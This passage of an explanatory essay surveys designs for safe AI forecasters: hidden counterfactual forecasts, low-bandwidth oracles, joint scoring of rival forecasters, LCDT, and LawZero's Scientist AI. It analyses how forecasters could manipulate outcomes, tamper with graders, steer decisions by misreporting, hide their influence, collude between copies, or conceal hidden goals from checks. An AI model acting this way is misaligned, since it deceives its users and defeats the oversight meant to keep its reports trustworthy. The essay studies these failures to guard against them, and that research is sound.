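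This simple version assumes that a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, so it doesn't cover warnings, though Heitzig's general method does. A wide range is less useful than a single number. The forecaster also has to know how people would respond to many possible reports, but it only observes their response to the one it makes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead has the predictor model the effects of releasing its answer, but keeps those effects from influencing its training.

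### Emails and graders

A forecaster can still influence an event in other ways when nobody reads its forecast. Suppose a purchasing system can send an email that turns a 50% chance of a late delivery into a certainty. Under ordinary Brier scoring, sending it would gain the system 0.25 points. If only the hidden forecasts are scored, and they make up 1% of the total, the average gain is 0.0025 points. At $1,000 a point, the gain falls from $250 to $2.50, which might be too little to tempt a person. But an AI that loses no reward by sending the email has an incentive to send it, however small the gain. A developer who multiplied the rewards by 100 to make up for scoring so few forecasts would also restore the full average gain.

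Armstrong suggests extending the design to other routes by having the AI evaluate each action as if a forbidden route carried only the effects of some default action. For example, the purchasing system would calculate its expected score as if the supplier had received no email, even if it had sent one. The developers would have to list every forbidden route, and the AI would need a good enough causal model to calculate what would happen without them.

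The forecaster might also attack the grading system. Dai originally argued that this couldn't happen if the outcome was recorded independently and a secure program measured the distance between the outcome and the hidden forecast. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the program is still a physical system, which a capable forecaster might find a way to influence. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the usual training method, gradient descent, doesn't optimise for such tampering. He thought the real question was what goal the model ends up with.

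Dai came to see this as a harder problem. A model that tries to be accurate and a model that tries to get a good score from the grader behave identically until there is a chance to tamper with the grading. Even the model that tries to be accurate might change the outcome to match its forecast. Dai concluded that the design needs a model that acts as if it had no influence on the outcome, even if it does, and that such a model is rather unnatural for training to produce.

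### Several forecasters at once

Hiding one forecast achieves little if people read another on the same question. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if nobody will see its own forecast, but takes into account that people will see the other's.

Suppose two such forecasters predict the share price, with separate draws, and both start at 40%. When the first forecast is hidden, traders usually still see the second, so the chance is 52%. The first forecaster learns to say 52%, the second then learns to say 59%, and eventually both say 70%, which is the fixed point again, although neither has gained from its own influence. This does no harm in the share example, where 70% is accurate. But the earlier bank example had several fixed points, and two forecasters could lead each other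 to the one at 90%, which would probably cause a run.

The forecasters could do even better by cooperating. If both announced 100%, each one's published forecasts would raise the chance to 88% when the other's forecast was hidden. Their hidden forecasts would then score −0.12 on average instead of −0.21. Either could score slightly better by switching to 88%, so cooperation works only if each expects the other to reason the same way. Rubi and Johannes hope that ordinary training won't produce forecasters that reason this way, but they can't rule it out. Two copies of the same model seem especially likely to do so.

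A shared draw solves both problems. If the operators always hide the two forecasts together, traders see neither whenever either one counts toward reward. With separate draws, both forecasts would be hidden for only one question in 10,000. However, competing companies would have to agree to go without their forecasts at the same time, and a new forecaster that didn't join would bring the problem back.

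Even a single forecaster can run into this problem if a user asks again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a hidden question to a second oracle. If users always did this, they would see the second answer 99% of the time, and almost every score for the first oracle would come from a world in which people had read a forecast. Rubi and Johannes expect users to ask again, perhaps in different words. Operators can block exact repeats, but a forecast of a company's sales also reveals a lot about its share price, so related questions need to share a draw.

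Rubi and Johannes also consider asking for a forecast of a world in which no oracles exist. People in that world would want to build one, so the designers would have to assume that oracles are impossible. The forecast would then describe a world very different from ours, and no random draw could supply training examples of it.

### Caring only about the present question

The AI earns no reward for a published forecast, but that forecast could make later questions easier. For example, an alarming forecast might lead an exchange to suspend trading in a company's shares. Next week's share price would then be easy to predict, and 1% of the AI's forecasts next week would count toward its reward. Rubi and Johannes add that a forecaster could distort its answers so that people ask it easier questions.

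The design is therefore safe only if the forecaster is myopic and ignores later questions. Shutting it down before anyone reads the answer doesn't guarantee this, because the forecaster might care about the rewards of later copies of itself. In the discussion of Dai's post, Christiano said that most training algorithms in use at least roughly converge to maximising the reward within each episode. Evan Hubinger thought that a model could still learn to care about later episodes, because a goal that doesn't stop at the end of an episode may be simpler or more natural. Rubi and Johannes thought training would probably produce myopic forecasters by default, but knew of no way to guarantee it or test for it.

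### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the forecaster's influence instead of its reward. A low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a short list of answers that the operators believe are harmless, such as "yes" and "no", so it can't write a long message that persuades someone to release it. People read every answer and every answer can earn a reward, so the operators don't have to waste any questions.

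For example, the operators could ask which of 32 companies' shares will perform best next week. The oracle would earn 1 if it chose the best performer, 0 if it chose the worst, and an amount in between, based on rank, if it chose any other. The method also works for questions without a clear right answer. To find out which research project deserves money, the operators could fund the oracle's choice and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

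Choosing one of 32 answers conveys five bits of information. If the operators think five bits is the longest safe message, they might ask each of two oracles for half of a ten-bit answer, which allows 1,024 possibilities. But the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this only if the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. A single oracle also has to be myopic, or it could spread a dangerous message over several answers.

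A short answer can still make itself come true. If the oracle names a small company as next week's best performer, investors may buy its shares and make the answer correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle answers. This condition is weaker than exogeneity, because the answer may increase the winner's lead as long as the same company would have won anyway. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it.

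A probability rounded to the nearest percentage point contains less than seven bits, yet a forecast of 90% can cause a bank run. Limiting forecasts to a short list of allowed answers therefore mainly protects against persuasive text. An operator could combine this limit with hidden forecasts by publishing only numbers and rewarding the AI only for the numbers that stay hidden.

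## Can rival forecasters cancel each other's incentive?

A forecast often changes an event because someone reads it and acts. The reader can avoid this by asking for conditional forecasts, one for each possible action, and comparing them before choosing an action. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast global temperatures separately for several air pollution scenarios.

Boeken and colleagues show that forecasting the outcome of each possible action solves the social-distancing example, in which no single published forecast could be correct. A forecaster can say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both forecasts stay correct whatever the officials decide. The method works only if the forecast affects the event solely through the action. For a bank run, it wouldn't be enough to ask what happens if the central bank steps in, because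 depositors would also read the forecast and might react to it.

Conditional forecasts also create a new problem, because the forecaster can influence which action people choose.

### Steering the choice

In the intensive care example, a patient's risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The hospital now asks for both numbers and chooses whichever action has the lower forecast risk. The table shows the forecaster's average reward for an honest answer and for a lie.

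| Forecast without care | Forecast with care | Hospital's choice | Real risk of death | Average Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | Extra care | 20% | −0.16 |
| 90% | 95% | No extra care | 90% | −0.09 |

As Hudson points out, the forecaster scores best by making the extra care look useless. The lie gains it 0.07 points because a 90% risk is easier to predict than a 20% risk. If the care reduced the risk to 5%, an honest forecaster would score about −0.05 and have no reason to lie. The hospital couldn't detect the lie from its records, because the false forecast is about care that no patient received and the other forecast would be exactly right.

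Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee honesty from a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. Symmetric rules are attractive because nobody has to specify which outcomes are good.

### Choosing at random

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using betting markets to make decisions. A decision market takes bets on what would happen under each action, then cancels the bets on actions the decision-maker rejects. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with the market about B but believes A's chance is 70%.

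The expert can earn money only by correcting A's forecast, and only if the manager hires A. So the expert has a reason to push B's forecast below 70%. The manager then hires A and cancels the bets on B, including the expert's dishonest one.

Chen and colleagues prove that such a market can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The organiser divides each score by the probability of the chosen action. Suppose the hospital withholds extra care from a random 1% of patients. It multiplies those patients' scores by 100 and the others' by about 1.01. An honest forecaster then averages −0.09 − 0.16 = −0.25 points, and it can't raise this by changing how often the hospital gives the care. Claiming that care leads to a 95% risk would lower its average by 0.56 points.

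This would cause about 70 extra deaths among 10,000 such patients, as many as hiding 1% of the forecasts from the doctors would cause. Making the random choice rarer would save lives but require larger multipliers, and the organiser's worst-case payment grows without limit as the probability of a random choice approaches zero. A developer training an AI would also wait longer for each example of a rejected action. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment isn't credible, because managers prefer to hire the faster developer.

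Uncertainty about other people's forecasts can sometimes replace the random draw. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), a fixed decision rule can work under certain conditions if everyone reports at the same time, without seeing the other reports. Nobody then knows which action their report will lead to.

Another solution is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. Under the Brier reward, a lone forecaster receives −0.25 on average if the decision-maker takes the better action and −0.19 if the forecaster talks them into the worse one. Boeken and colleagues would instead give the forecaster a reward equal to the decision-maker's benefit plus a small bonus for accuracy. If success is worth 1 point and the accuracy bonus is at most 0.2, the forecaster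 receives 0.65 on average for being honest and 0.41 for lying.

The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, so the decision-maker needs to know roughly how large that difference is. Like the bonus for a good outcome, this method also requires someone to decide what each outcome is worth, and the forecaster would gain by falsifying the reports of success.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

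Hudson's solution keeps an ordinary scoring rule but uses two forecasters. Each receives its own score minus its rival's, so their rewards always add up to zero. Hudson calls this a joint scoring rule. If the hospital chooses an action that makes the outcome easier to predict, both forecasters' scores rise equally, so neither's reward changes.

The hospital also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In the main version, it uses the more favourable forecast for each action, which here means the lower risk of death. Both forecasters know the true risks.

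| Forecaster (without care, with care) | Rival (without care, with care) | Hospital's choice | Forecaster's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 20% | 90%, 20% | Extra care | 0 |
| 90%, 95% | 90%, 95% | No extra care | 0 |
| 90%, 20% | 90%, 95% | Extra care | 0.56 |

If both forecasters tell the lie that raised a lone forecaster's score, neither gains anything. Either could then gain 0.56 points by truthfully forecasting 20%, because the hospital would believe that forecast, give the care and find that the rival had been badly wrong.

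Exaggerating the benefits of a bad action doesn't help a forecaster win either. Suppose both forecasters say that the risk without extra care is only 10%, so the hospital withholds the care. If one switches to the honest 90%, the hospital still acts on the other forecaster's 10%. Most of the patients die, and the honest forecaster wins by 0.64 points.

Hudson's proof generalises these two cases. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster could do better by changing only its own report. With two forecasters, either one can guarantee a reward of zero by copying the other, so in equilibrium both average zero. Any lie that leads to the wrong choice would let a forecaster earn more than zero, so it can't be part of an equilibrium. The decision-maker therefore always takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and both forecasters report honestly about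 that action.

The forecasters have less reason to be honest about the rejected actions. If both said the risk without extra care was 30% instead of 90%, the hospital would still give the care, and neither could gain by correcting the number. The hospital would choose correctly for this patient but greatly underestimate the value of the care, which would matter if it had too few beds for everyone. Choosing at random among the acceptable actions would reward honesty about all of them. Unlike a decision market with a single forecaster, this method never requires the hospital to take a terrible action.

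Two forecasters are also enough if the decision-maker averages their forecasts and has preferences that meet a mild consistency condition. Hudson proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this guarantee must use this subtraction to set the forecasters against each other, and concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

The list of actions has to be detailed enough that forecasters can't influence choices left off it. In Hudson's example, a diner asks which restaurant to visit but not which dish to order. A forecaster could still influence the order by predicting that the diner won't enjoy an expensive dish. More detail means more options, but the diner can repeatedly split them in half and compare the halves, so ten comparisons are enough for about a thousand meals.

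### Experiments with joint scores

Hudson tested the method on simulated decisions with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose the actions with the best forecasts. The training gave the forecaster credit for its influence on the choice, to see whether competition would prevent manipulation.

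A forecaster trained alone became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The forecaster's manipulation of the decision-maker reinforced itself, because being wrong about an action gave the forecaster more incentive to steer the decision-maker away from it and less incentive to correct the error. With joint scores, accuracy across all the actions kept rising and the decision-maker did better. Both differences were statistically significant.

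A second experiment tested ways to remove manipulation that a model had already learned. Competition with an identical copy worked about as well as no longer giving the model credit for its influence. Competition between two slightly different versions, made by randomly switching off parts of the network, reduced the manipulation faster and further than just removing the credit.

Removing the credit is easy in a simulation, where the developer can calculate how each forecast affects the choice. With real decisions, the measured score already includes the forecaster's influence, and subtracting a rival's score could be a practical way to remove that influence from the score. But the networks in these experiments were small and could only make forecasts, and a formula made the decisions instead of a human.

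*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, December 2026), a follow-up, applies the competition to language models. It addresses the problem that a full forecast may contain too many outcomes for a person to read. In its example, a company is choosing between old and new software, each of which could exceed its target, meet it, fail slightly or fail badly. The old software is slightly better overall, but a summary that combines the two kinds of failure makes the new software look better by hiding its higher risk of failing badly.

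In Hudson and colleagues' "second opinion" method, one AI proposes a way to group the outcomes and another may split the groups further. The proposer gets a higher reward for a simpler grouping but a large penalty if a split changes the decision. The two AIs' rewards again add up to zero. The proposer's best choice is the simplest grouping for which no further split would change the decision. Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can generally get this grouping from a single AI.

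In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, decide which of two programs was better. When asked only for tests, Opus proposed nearly 14 on average. Insisting that the tests be simple and relevant reduced this to just under two, but Sonnet then made worse decisions. Prompts that told Opus to act as if it were competing under the new rules led to better decisions with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts did, although no opponent actually replied in this experiment.

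Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open models with the competitive reward. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and accuracy fell significantly for only one of the eight. This shows that developers can train language models with such rewards, although these models chose evidence and could not influence a real event.

### When one forecaster knows more

Hudson's theorem assumes all forecasters have the same beliefs. A forecaster that knows more than its rival may again have a reason to steer the choice.

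Suppose an informed forecaster reports the true probability, *q*, and its rival reports *r*. Under the Brier reward, the informed forecaster beats its rival by (*r* − *q*)² on average. In the hospital, an uninformed rival might answer 50% to both questions. The informed forecaster would then win by 0.09 points if the hospital gave the extra care and by 0.16 if it didn't. If the hospital averaged the forecasts, the informed forecaster could make the hospital withhold the care by claiming that the risk with care is 95%. This would gain it 0.07 points, as much as the lie gained without a rival.

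In general, a better-informed forecaster gains by steering people towards the action its rival is most wrong about. That action isn't necessarily the most predictable or the best. A similar assumption appears in *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which concludes that markets that pay traders without ever observing the outcome are truthful only if the traders have the same prior beliefs.

Using two copies of one model is a simple way to give the forecasters the same knowledge. Small differences between them may not matter much, since the slightly different versions in Hudson's experiment didn't become dishonest. But copies also share mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten AI traders in a simulated market tended to fail together on hard questions. If both of the hospital's forecasters sincerely believed that extra care was harmful,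 they would both earn zero, and the hospital might never try the care and discover the error.

### Influence that the rival can't see

A forecaster can also gain an advantage by secretly changing the event. Suppose two forecasters both believe that a delivery has a 50% chance of being late. One secretly emails the supplier, makes the delay certain and forecasts 100%. It scores 0, while its rival, still forecasting 50%, scores −0.25. If the rival sees the email, it also forecasts 100% and the advantage disappears.

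| What the forecaster does | Gain when scored alone | Gain when scored against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Openly makes a 50% event certain | 0.25 | 0 |
| Secretly makes a 50% event certain | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Openly prevents a 90% event | 0.09 | 0 |
| Secretly prevents a 90% event | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Competition therefore removes the reward for open influence but not for hidden influence. It greatly increases the reward for secretly causing a surprise, as when the predictor bribes the favourite to leave an election. It also gives the forecaster a new reason to hide its actions.

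A rival may be able to guess the plan, especially if it is a copy of the same model. The forecaster could still keep the outcome hidden by privately tossing a coin to decide whether to make the delivery late or on time. Even a copy that knew about the plan could do no better than forecast 50%.

Competition helps after the forecasts are in. A forecaster with no rival that has reported 90% still gains by making the event more likely. If it has a rival that also reported 90%, it gains nothing by doing this, because any change affects both scores equally. If the forecasts differ, the forecaster that gave the higher probability gains by making the event more likely, and the other gains by making it less likely.

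Hudson replies that a purely predictive model can, by default, only make predictions, but this reply doesn't cover a forecaster that can send emails or spend money.

Before either forecaster reports, a developer could show each one a complete log of what its rival has done. Each would then know about the other's influence, so that influence would earn nothing. But the log would also reveal the rival's research, so neither forecaster would gain by finding evidence first. The formula (*r* − *q*)² applies equally to a secret discovery and a secret email.

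### Collusion between copies

AI systems can learn to cooperate against the interests of the people who use them. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes language models that priced goods for competing sellers and settled above the competitive level without being told to collude. Simpler learning algorithms had already done the same.

Two forecasters with a joint score have no shared profit to collude over, unlike sellers, who can all make more money by keeping prices high. The forecasters' rewards add up to zero whatever they agree to say. This is an advantage over a pair of counterfactual oracles, which could both score better by announcing 100%. The forecasters also wouldn't gain by making next week's questions easier, as long as the questions became easier for both.

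With three forecasters, two can gain at the expense of the third. Suppose each receives its own score minus the average of the other two, and two of them secretly make a 50% event certain. Each conspirator gains 0.125 points and the third loses 0.25. But coalitions can also be useful. If a decision-maker averages three or more forecasts, one honest forecaster may be unable to change a bad decision. Hudson proves that the decision-maker still gets the right action if the forecasters can form groups, because the others can gain together by exposing a liar.

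A joint score doesn't stop forecasters from colluding for some other purpose. Suppose two copies of a model both want the hospital to save money, whatever happens to the patients. If both claim that extra care is useless, each earns zero, the same as if both were honest. Either could earn 0.56 points by telling the truth while the other lied, but it might not if it cared more about the hospital's budget. Boutilier's proposed payments could cancel this preference only if the developer knew about it.

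Two copies of a model may also reason that they will always give the same answer. Each would then expect a reward of zero for any forecast, so the score would give it no reason to be honest. Hudson's theorem avoids this by assuming that each forecaster treats its rival's answer as fixed. A copy that reasoned this way would expect to win by telling the truth whenever the other lied. Training can encourage this reasoning by holding one copy's forecast constant while adjusting the other, as Hudson's experiments did. But a model that later works out that it is facing its own copy may reason differently.

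## Can a predictor be built to disregard the effects of its forecasts?

Hidden forecasts and competition change the rewards a forecaster can get, but not the forecaster itself. Another approach is to build a forecaster that ignores its own influence when it chooses a forecast. Developers could then ask it about bank runs and elections almost as safely as about the weather. Dai thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce such a model, so the proposals change either how the model makes decisions or how developers train it.

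### A decision rule that ignores other people's reactions

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best expected effects. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a "lonely" variant, LCDT. Before an LCDT agent compares its options, it cuts the last link in every causal path from its own action to another agent's decision, or to one of its own later decisions. It still expects other agents to act, but it assumes that its current action won't change their choices.

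In the concert example, the chance of a sellout is 0.3 + 0.5*p* after an announcement of *p*. An LCDT forecaster starts with an expectation of what it will announce, and assumes that ticket buyers respond to that expectation rather than to the real announcement. If it expects to announce 60%, it puts the chance of a sellout at 60% and announces 60%, the honest fixed point. In its model, announcing 100% would sell no extra tickets, so it has no reason to do so. But if it started by expecting to announce 100%, it would announce 80%, and the real chance would be 70%. LCDT's designers don't know how an agent should form this expectation. That made no difference in the problems they studied, but it matters for forecasts.

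The main objection is that the agent has to believe absurd things. One commenter imagines an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn someone's kite. The agent may predict that the kite will be gone, but it must assume that the owner is as likely as before to keep flying it. It therefore gives no weight to the harm it does by taking away people's options. One of the designers accepted this, since they wanted a rule that prevents deception and didn't expect it to make an agent good. An agent that sees no way to influence its overseers has no reason to behave well only while they watch, so developers would notice its bad behaviour in training and could correct it.

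Another limitation is that the rule blocks only routes through other agents. An LCDT forecaster would expect no benefit from emailing a supplier to delay a delivery, but it could still gain by warming a thermometer. The forecaster's world model must also label other agents correctly. If it represented the supplier's staff as a physical mechanism, the forecaster would again expect to benefit from sending the email.

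### Training that never sees the consequences

The Scientist AI is a more ambitious proposal from LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. Bengio's team set out the safety argument in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system's core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement in ordinary language and gives the probability that it is true, given any other statements the user supplies.

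The training target is the Bayesian posterior. To calculate it, one would start with a very broad set of possible explanations of the world, give the simpler ones more weight, then reweight them by how well they account for the data. No computer could do this exactly, but the starting weights and the data determine the right answer to each question. The developers fix the dataset before training starts.

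Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that no part of it may reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the Predictor for the real, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. Training on resolved questions meets part of this requirement, since nobody can change a stored outcome. LawZero extends the requirement to choosing between saved versions of the model.

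Goals could also enter through the training text. People write to persuade, flatter and sell, and a model that learns to imitate them may pick up their aims. LawZero's dataset therefore records most text only as a report that someone said something. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues use Ptolemy as an example in *The Scientist AI*. It is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it doesn't. The Predictor has to give the claim itself a separate probability of being true, as part of explaining why Ptolemy wrote it. Users can then ask what is true instead of what a person would say.

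The dataset contains no answers to questions about the future. In one design that Bengio's team describes, training fits the Predictor's beliefs about how the world works to past data, and fits its answers about the future to those beliefs. Training never adjusts the beliefs to fit the answers. If it did, the Predictor might adopt a belief about past bank runs because of what that belief implies about future ones, even if another belief explained the records better.

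### A forecast as an intervention

A Predictor that did not account for its own influence would be wrong about every event that its forecasts affect. Bengio's team wants it to predict that influence accurately without gaining from it. During training, each question about a performative event therefore specifies the forecast that people will see. In Fornasiere and colleagues' version, the question is roughly, "You may give a different answer, but how likely would the event be if you were to output *q*?" This treats the published forecast as an intervention, do(*q*).

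For the concert, the right answer is 50% if the website announces 40%, 60% if it announces 60%, and 80% if it announces 100%. Each question specifies the announcement, so the Predictor can't choose it. Its penalty depends only on how far each answer is from the one the data support, so the Predictor can do equally well on all three questions. Under ordinary Brier scoring, announcing 100% was attractive because it made the outcome more predictable, but that extra predictability doesn't improve the Predictor's score here.

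Each of these questions has one right answer even when no published forecast could be correct. In the intensive care example, announcing a 60% risk of death leaves the risk at 90%, while announcing 80% triggers the extra care and reduces the risk to 20%. Neither announcement matches its result, but the Predictor can still learn both results, so the training target doesn't need a fixed point. The difficulty comes later, when someone has to choose which number to publish.

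### Choosing the forecast to publish

A separate program, called the scaffold, makes that decision. It looks for a number *q* that the Predictor still gives when the question states that people will see *q*. If there are several such fixed points, the scaffold has to choose between them using explicit criteria that people can audit. One acceptable criterion is the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm.

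In the bank example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once published. A scaffold instructed to prevent bank runs would publish 10%, without losing accuracy. It would still steer the outcome, but towards an aim that people had written down and could inspect.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing a forecast without regard to its consequences, for example by picking the one that commits the least about the future. For the bank, this would presumably be 60%, which makes a run six times as likely as a forecast of 10% does. Such a rule spares developers from deciding which outcome is good, but it seems a poor choice when almost everyone agrees on which outcome is good.

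If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can publish the forecast that comes closest to the result it produces. In the hospital example, that forecast is 70%, the same one that earned the highest Brier reward and left patients without the extra care. An honest Predictor can't prevent this on its own, so the hospital would have to give the scaffold a criterion that includes deaths.

The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer being released, and the scaffold compares the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by a set limit or more, the scaffold withholds it. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run if no forecast is published. Publishing the 60% forecast would raise the log-odds by 2.6, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would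 block it.

As Bengio's team acknowledges, this rule assumes that saying nothing is the safe choice. In the hospital, saying nothing also leaves the risk of death at 90%, so the 70% forecast does no more harm and the guardrail would allow it.

### Swapping equally likely futures

Developers can enforce the ban on training signals by checking their code. Bengio's team also defines mathematically what it means for a predictor to have no preference between outcomes.

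A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same whenever the possible futures are rearranged and the questions are translated to match. The rearrangement must leave the past alone and preserve every starting probability. For example, it could swap heads and tails in a coin toss tomorrow, along with everything that follows from each.

The team proves that the Bayesian posterior has this property. A predictor that answers 50% to every question also has it, so the property doesn't guarantee accuracy. A partly trained network will usually lack it because of innocent mistakes, such as being slightly worse at predicting what happens after tails. The team therefore applies the requirement to the training process, where each update has to treat a predictor and its rearranged version the same way.

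*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* illustrates the definition with a random walk. A counter moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. The Predictor announces the chance of a step to the right, and any announcement between 25% and 75% becomes the real chance. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor with a secret target could steer the counter without making a false forecast. To reach +10, it would announce 75% whenever the counter was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

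Swapping left and right turns each possible future into an equally likely one. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give opposite forecasts at opposite positions. If it announces a 75% chance of a step to the right at −5, it must announce 25% at +5. It must announce 50% at zero. The table shows the announced chance of a step to the right under three ways of steering.

| Position | Steering to +10 | Steering to 0 | Steering to +10 or −10, whichever is nearer |
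|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| −5 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| +5 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| +15 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Consistent with the left-right swap? | No | Yes | Yes |

The definition excludes steering to +10, because the forecasts at −5 and +5 are both 75%. As the team points out, it doesn't exclude steering to zero. If zero represented a market crash, a predictor could satisfy this symmetry and still steer the market into one. It could also pull the counter towards +10, provided it pulled equally hard towards −10 on the other side.

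The swap also fails to exclude the basic incentive that a Brier reward gives a forecaster, which is to make each step predictable, wherever the counter goes. The forecaster averages −0.25 when it announces 50% and about −0.19 when it announces 25% or 75%. It could announce 75% everywhere to the right of zero, 25% everywhere to the left and 50% at zero, and still treat left and right alike. The ban on rewarding consequences therefore has to rule this forecaster out.

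More symmetry gives more protection. In a second example, the counter moves around a ring, and a random draw after release decides where it starts. This makes all positions interchangeable, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular one. Real events are rarely so symmetrical. A bank's survival and failure are seldom equally likely, and it may be hard to describe a rearrangement that swaps them. The team says the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the Predictor's language can express, and leaves open how many it can express.

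### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training that never rewards harm could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio's team calls a predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit compared with giving no answer. Their main theorem is that, at any point in training, the probability that the predictor is dangerous is at most C × R.

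- **R** measures how rare dangerous predictors are. Sort randomly initialised networks into groups with similar errors on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group.
- **C** measures how far training favours them. It is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any group.

For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The theorem follows from a few lines of algebra if we assume that a finite C exists. Its practical value depends on whether C × R is small, which the team argues for but does not prove.

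The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio (2025) had already argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The July paper gives the example of a Predictor that screens a mental health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong approvals for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the networks in a group would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that would make all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

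The team offers this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. In a real network, they would probably be related, because the same weights produce every answer. One mistaken belief, for example that flattery is always harmless, could lead to thousands of wrong approvals.

The argument also doesn't cover harms that a single bad answer can cause. One published forecast can start a bank run, so the argument gives no reason to think that predictors that would publish such a forecast are rare. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power either.

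C may be small because training contains no signal that specifically favours dangerous predictors. Training could favour them only if they happened to share a feature that it favours for another reason. Researchers could look for such a feature, or search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar errors. Finding many would show that R is not small, but a search that found none would be inconclusive. Researchers can't sample random networks and count how many of the accurate ones are dangerous, because random networks almost never predict well.

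The team has a simpler argument for a fully trained Predictor. If the Predictor matches the posterior, and the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, then the Predictor would be safe too. But the posterior's safety behind the guardrail is also an assumption. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small increases in risk can add up. If 500 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the increases added together, the probability of disaster would rise from 0.1% to about 13%.

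### Choosing and retraining models after release

If developers chose between released versions of a forecaster by their accuracy, they would favour versions that bring about what they predict. LawZero's rules therefore require developers to choose using only the fixed dataset. Developers may find this rule hard to follow, because accuracy on new events is the most convincing evidence that a forecaster works. The rule also doesn't apply to customers, who will probably prefer the company whose forecasts come true.

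Developers will eventually want to retrain the Predictor on newer data, and its earlier forecasts will have affected some of the events in that data. Bengio's team allows this if the developers add the outcomes to a larger dataset as ordinary observations and use it for a new training run. The first run gives the Predictor no reward for influencing that later data. But if the second run starts from the old network instead of a randomly initialized one, self-fulfilling forecasts will need the least correction.

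The new Predictor also has to work out how the earlier forecasts affected people. As with rain forecasts, even if the dataset records every forecast and outcome, this alone doesn't show what the forecasts caused. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique that apparently addresses an earlier version of the proposal, argues that no amount of data can reveal causes unless one makes causal assumptions or takes actions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic doubted that these would help much.

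LawZero partly concedes the difficulty. Fornasiere and colleagues say it is an open problem how to get accurate answers about what would happen if the Predictor gave a different forecast. The July paper suggests creating small artificial situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. This data might teach the Predictor that people react to forecasts, but depositors who fear for their savings may react very differently from participants in a small experiment.

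The critic also warns that an honest answer can be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is supposed to block such an answer, but it can only do so if the Predictor forecasts the harm.

### Hidden goals

A capable network might develop a goal of its own during training, such as making its forecasts come true, and conceal it. Bengio's team replies that pursuing such a goal would require coordinated departures from the posterior, which the training objective penalises. The Predictor also has no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

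The design also makes the system give reasons. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements relevant to a question, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. For a bank, these might include statements about its debts and its depositors. If the Predictor's final answer hid the risk of a run, it would tend to conflict with the probabilities given to those statements, and training penalises such conflicts. The team accepts that this doesn't fully solve the problem of getting a model to reveal the information it has learned. A goal that the network never expresses in words could escape detection.

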